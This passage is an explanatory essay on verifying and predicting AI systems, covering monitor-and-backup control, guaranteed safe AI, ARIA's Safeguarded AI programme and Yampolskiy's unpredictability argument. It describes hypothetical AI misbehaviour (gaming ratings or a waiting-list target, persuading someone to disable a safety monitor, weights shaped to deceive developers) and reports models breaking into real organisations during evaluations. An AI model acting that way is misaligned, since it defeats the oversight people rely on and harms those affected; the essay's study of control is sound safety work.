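The principle assumes that x consists of random bits, but the messages people send to a chatbot are not random. ARC suggests adding a generative model that turns random bits into realistic inputs. For example, to study a program that classifies animal pictures, one would analyse it together with a model that generates animal pictures from random noise. The estimate would then be correct only for the pictures that this model generates.

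Another approach is to use samples to learn about the inputs while still analysing the network mechanistically. Suppose we want to estimate the average output of a network that computes ReLU(x), and we know that x is normal with variance 1 but not that its mean is 0. Averaging the outputs on 100 samples gives a mean squared error of 0.0034. Using the same samples to estimate the mean of x, then calculating the average output from a formula, reduces the error to about 0.0025. This improvement depends on knowing the shape of the input distribution, and nobody knows that shape for ordinary text.

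The Alignment Research Center (ARC) justifies treating a model's weights and natural data differently by arguing that training may have shaped the weights to deceive the model's developers, whereas nothing has shaped natural data to do so. This argument is less convincing for messages from people trying to make the model misbehave. According to the 2026 account, ARC had spent very little time on problems involving real data, though it thought it could now break them down into well-defined technical questions.

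## Predicting an agent in its environment

A bound or an estimate for a network applies to a stated set of inputs. But when an AI system drives a car or runs commands on a computer, each output changes what the system receives next. Suppose a verifier proves that a driving network never requests an acceleration above 2 m/s². We can't predict from this bound alone whether the car will hit a wall, because that also depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance to the wall.

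To predict what will happen, we need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the agent's environment. We also need a specification that refers to that environment, such as "the car never runs into the wall", and not only to the network's output.

### A car that must stop in time

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at v = 20 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s². It needs v/b = 4 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) = 40 m. If the wall is closer than that, no controller can prevent a collision.

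Forty metres is not enough if the controller may do something else before it brakes. Suppose a safety program checks the car every T = 0.1 seconds, and the controller may accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² until the next check. In the worst case, the car covers vT + AT²/2 = 2.01 m in that time and reaches a speed of v + AT = 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m. The controller can therefore have a free choice only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

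d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b),

which is 42.8 m here.

At each check, the safety program tests this condition. If it holds, the controller may choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s². If not, the program brakes at full strength until the next check. A car that starts with enough room to stop will therefore never hit the wall. While it brakes at full strength, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it still has enough room. While the controller chooses, the car can't go further or faster than in the worst case, for which the condition leaves enough room. The same argument applies between every check and the next, for as long as the car drives.

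The proof holds however the controller makes its choices, whether it is a network with a trillion weights, a random number generator or a person who is trying to crash. The safety program evaluates one formula ten times a second without analysing the network, whereas a network verifier has to bound every unit. But we can predict very little else from the proof. For example, the car might stop half a kilometre too early or never set off.

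The rule is also stricter than necessary. It applies the brakes at 42 m, even though holding a constant speed would use only 2 m before the next check and leave the 40 m needed for braking. A safety program that receives the requested acceleration can use that value in place of A and intervene less often. Less frequent checks require more room. With one check per second, the required distance at 20 m/s rises from 42.8 m to 69.4 m.

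The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 42.8 m from the wall hits it at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. A designer who knows that braking varies between 3 and 5 m/s² can put b = 3 into the condition, which then requires about 70 m to the wall. The guarantee then holds on wet roads, but it holds on ice only if the designer also allowed for the weaker braking there.

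### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for control systems whose software was too complex to verify. A complex controller does the normal work, and a simple backup controller can bring the system to a safe state. A monitor hands control to the backup while there is still time to reach that state. In the example, the network is the complex controller, full braking is the backup and the formula is the monitor. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch from the network to the backup, but not the network itself.

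The pattern needs a backup that works from every state the monitor allows. A stationary car is usually safe, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. For an agent that sends emails or deletes files, there may be no backup that can undo a mistake, so the monitor would have to approve each irreversible action in advance.

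Proofs about real vehicles are longer than the one above because they must cover both a program that acts in separate steps and motion that continues between those steps. Systems that combine the two are called hybrid systems. André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team built KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that analyses a control program and the physics of the machine together. The user often doesn't need to solve the equations of motion, because it can be enough to prove that some quantity, such as the room a car would have left after an emergency stop, never crosses a limit.

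An error in the prover could make a false proof look valid. According to *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018), an interview with Platzer, the correctness of a proof in KeYmaera X depends on about 2,000 lines of code, compared with some 66,000 in the previous version. This small core checks every step, so the rest of the program can use any method to search for proofs.

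Platzer also wants vehicles to cope when their world model is wrong. A car might assume that the driver ahead is speeding up when that driver is slowing down to look for a parking space. He plans to give the car several models of what the driver may be doing and have it comply with those that best explain what it observes. This makes the car more flexible but weakens the guarantee, since the driver ahead may be doing something the car considers unlikely.

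Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that holds for n steps of the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps per second and an ε of one in a million, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of 96.5 per cent for an hour, but only 42 per cent for a day. One remedy they propose is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues.

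### Extending the proofs to general AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using proofs to control AI systems that are more capable than people. An AI could be required to supply a proof that its recommended action is safe before any machine carries it out, even if nobody understands how the AI works. A small program could check the proof, as in the extensions of the Linux verifier. Even the most intelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

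Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this rule. Chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Suppose a terrorist group wanted to design a virus with AI, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it with drones. None of the design program, the DNA synthesis machine or the drones would work without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all three checks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful approved systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into verified code, much as MIPS did for binary addition.

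A valid proof can still start from a false assumption. The proof about the car contains no logical error, and the car hits the wall on a wet road all the same. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore list the assumptions as a separate part of the system. What they call guaranteed safe AI has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which shows how far the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. They rank many possible versions of each part, including these:

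| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proven to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | A rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets | A formal definition of a comprehensive safety property |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

No one can write an exact model of human behaviour, so they suggest that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification for all of them. Suppose we replace the wall with a pedestrian who may walk towards the car at up to 2 m/s. The car needs up to 4.14 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian can cover 8.3 m in that time, so the controller has a free choice only when the pedestrian is more than about 51 m away. We don't have to predict what the pedestrian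 will do, but a set that includes every possible behaviour may leave the AI almost nothing it can safely do. If a child might run out from behind any parked car, the car could only crawl along the street.

### Specifying harm

The car's specification was easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a specification would be much harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the person who receives it and what they do next, so the specification would require a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

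A measurable substitute may work until an AI optimises for it. For example, the number of complaints might be a good measure of harmful advice while a chatbot is trying to be helpful, but one designed to minimise complaints could also do so by discouraging people from complaining. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Learning the specification from human choices has a different problem, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

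The behaviour of a whole system can be easier to specify than that of its parts. A designer can state precisely that a car must not collide with a pedestrian, but nobody has a formal definition of which patterns of pixels show one. Narrow properties are also easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. They regard these as useful even if the more ambitious proposals fail.

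### Objections to the world model

Critics with experience of formal methods doubt that anyone will soon have world models good enough to guarantee safety against serious AI threats. Existing proofs about deployed machines mostly concern their software. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool's guarantee covered only faults in the program, not a broken transistor or the landing itself.

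Biology is harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The synthesiser that Dalrymple and colleagues describe requires much less modelling, because it only has to refuse certain known pathogens. But checking orders against a list gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

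Even a world model with perfect rules needs accurate starting data. To predict how a particular person would react to a message, it could need a detailed map of that person's brain, and nobody is close to having one. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors in the map. If the process being predicted is chaotic, small errors in the starting data would also grow over time.

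It is also hard to know that a proof describes the actual machine and not a similar one with a faulty part or a hidden change. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, lists this among its open problems. Ammann notes that people who didn't carry out the verification need good reason to believe it applies to the system in question.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. They also argue that every other approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

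The last argument is the weakest. An attacker needs to model only one weakness, while a defender who wants a guarantee needs a model that covers every weakness. An AI's weights could also contain a good model of the world that no one can extract or use in a proof.

Omohundro replies to the critics that engineers should design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. The same reply works against arguments from undecidability. He gives the example of bridge engineers, who follow rules about materials and loads whose limits they know, instead of simulating every atom. A computer could check that a design follows those rules. He also points out that proving a property doesn't always require predicting every movement. For instance, the total energy of an ideal weight on a spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move.

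Bridges show how much good theory can achieve. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. But an attacker or a capable AI might search for conditions the designers forgot, which a bridge doesn't do. Omohundro's reply is strongest for things people build, such as software, locks and chips. It is much less convincing for human bodies and societies, which nobody can redesign to be easier to verify.

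*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof of safety would survive the next revision of physics. This seems a minor worry for most machines, since a new theory of gravity would not change how a car brakes. Ordinary mistakes about the environment are more likely. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which were run on the false assumption that the models could reach only test systems.

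### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million programme began in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, and should end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for using powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

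General AI models then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people inspect them.

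ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. On the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it dropped the round because high-risk AI might become openly available, contrary to an earlier assumption. People could then use the same AI without a gatekeeper, so showing that a gatekeeper works would do less to reduce the danger. Ammann, who took over as director, also wrote in the 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

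The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. An earlier American programme, HACMS, built verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Such proofs took so much human work that few organisations could afford them, but having AI write them may make them affordable to more.

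Software is also a much easier environment to model than a city or a human body, because the code specifies most of the rules. But it still isn't fully known. For example, a program might send ordinary requests to another company's database and trigger an undiscovered fault. Ruling this out would require modelling the database's code as well.

The programme has also done early work outside cybersecurity, where one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. These models may lead to better planning tools, but they are far from a safety guarantee for a general AI. The 2026 plan still includes certified combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a possible later application. So far, ARIA's change of course is evidence that its directors see verified software as a more urgent and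 achievable goal than guarantees for AI acting in the physical world.

### Predicting an agent that is smarter than us

If we cannot model an agent's environment in enough detail, we may still be able to use the agent's goals to predict what it will achieve. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that this approach has a strict limit, and claims to prove that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions even if they know its goals. He reasons that anyone who could predict these decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. That would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

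The argument leaves out the fact that people can use tools. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy with the same settings and random numbers. They could then play that move in a tournament without understanding it. They would be using the program's skill, not their own, so this doesn't contradict the claim that the program is the better player. Because this method is simulation, it may take as much computation as the original program, and in an open environment it also requires knowing the program's future inputs.

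Even without tools, Yampolskiy's proof would only show that nobody can predict every decision. A beginner can often guess that a grandmaster who has just lost a queen will recapture. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random predictions are possible and that we can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour, but he still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow, because a safety guarantee needs a limit on what can happen, not a forecast of each action. The rule for the car, for example, limits a superintelligent driver as much as a bad one. Complete safety may well be impossible, but a better reason to think so is that any world model could be wrong.

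Chess shows how an outcome can be more predictable than the actions that lead to it. The developers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91, and a lead of 800 points to 0.99. A much weaker player therefore has little idea of the opponent's next move but can be almost certain of the result. Yampolskiy cites the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

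This kind of prediction works only if we know the agent's goal. If a grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, a prediction based on their rating will be wrong. A trained AI's goal may be hard to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system trained to earn high ratings from people, which might learn either to do what people want or to take control of the ratings. Both goals lead to the same behaviour while the system cannot interfere with the ratings, so tests under those conditions cannot reveal which one it learned.

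We also need to know that the agent is capable enough to overcome the obstacles it faces. Elo ratings come from past games, so the prediction about chess relies partly on past performance and would be less reliable in a new kind of game. If two equally strong players both want to win, we can't predict the winner from their goals.

The rules of an environment also affect how well we can predict an agent in it. In chess, the rules fix every legal move and define what counts as winning, so a stronger player can surprise us only with a better sequence of legal moves. In most of life, a capable agent may find an option that nobody had thought of. Known laws of nature still exclude some options. For example, no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

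Finally, knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict the things we care about. We can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing how many pawns will be left on the board. If a capable AI has the goal of shortening a hospital's waiting list, we can expect the list to get shorter, but the AI might do this by scheduling operations more efficiently or by removing patients who are slow to answer letters. To predict which method it will choose, we need to know what else it values. Ruling out the second method requires a specification that mentions those patients.

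Developers can predict some of an agent's behaviour even without knowing its goal. Energy, money and information are useful for many different goals, so a capable agent is likely to seek them whatever its final goal is. Yampolskiy also accepts this. But such a prediction is vague about when and how the agent will act, so developers can learn of a risk from it without learning which safeguard will work.

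Limiting an agent's actions does not require knowing its goal, and the proof about the car holds even for a driver that wants to crash. But the proof assumes that the driver can affect the world only through the accelerator and the brakes. If the driver can also persuade a passenger to disconnect the safety program, the proof no longer applies.
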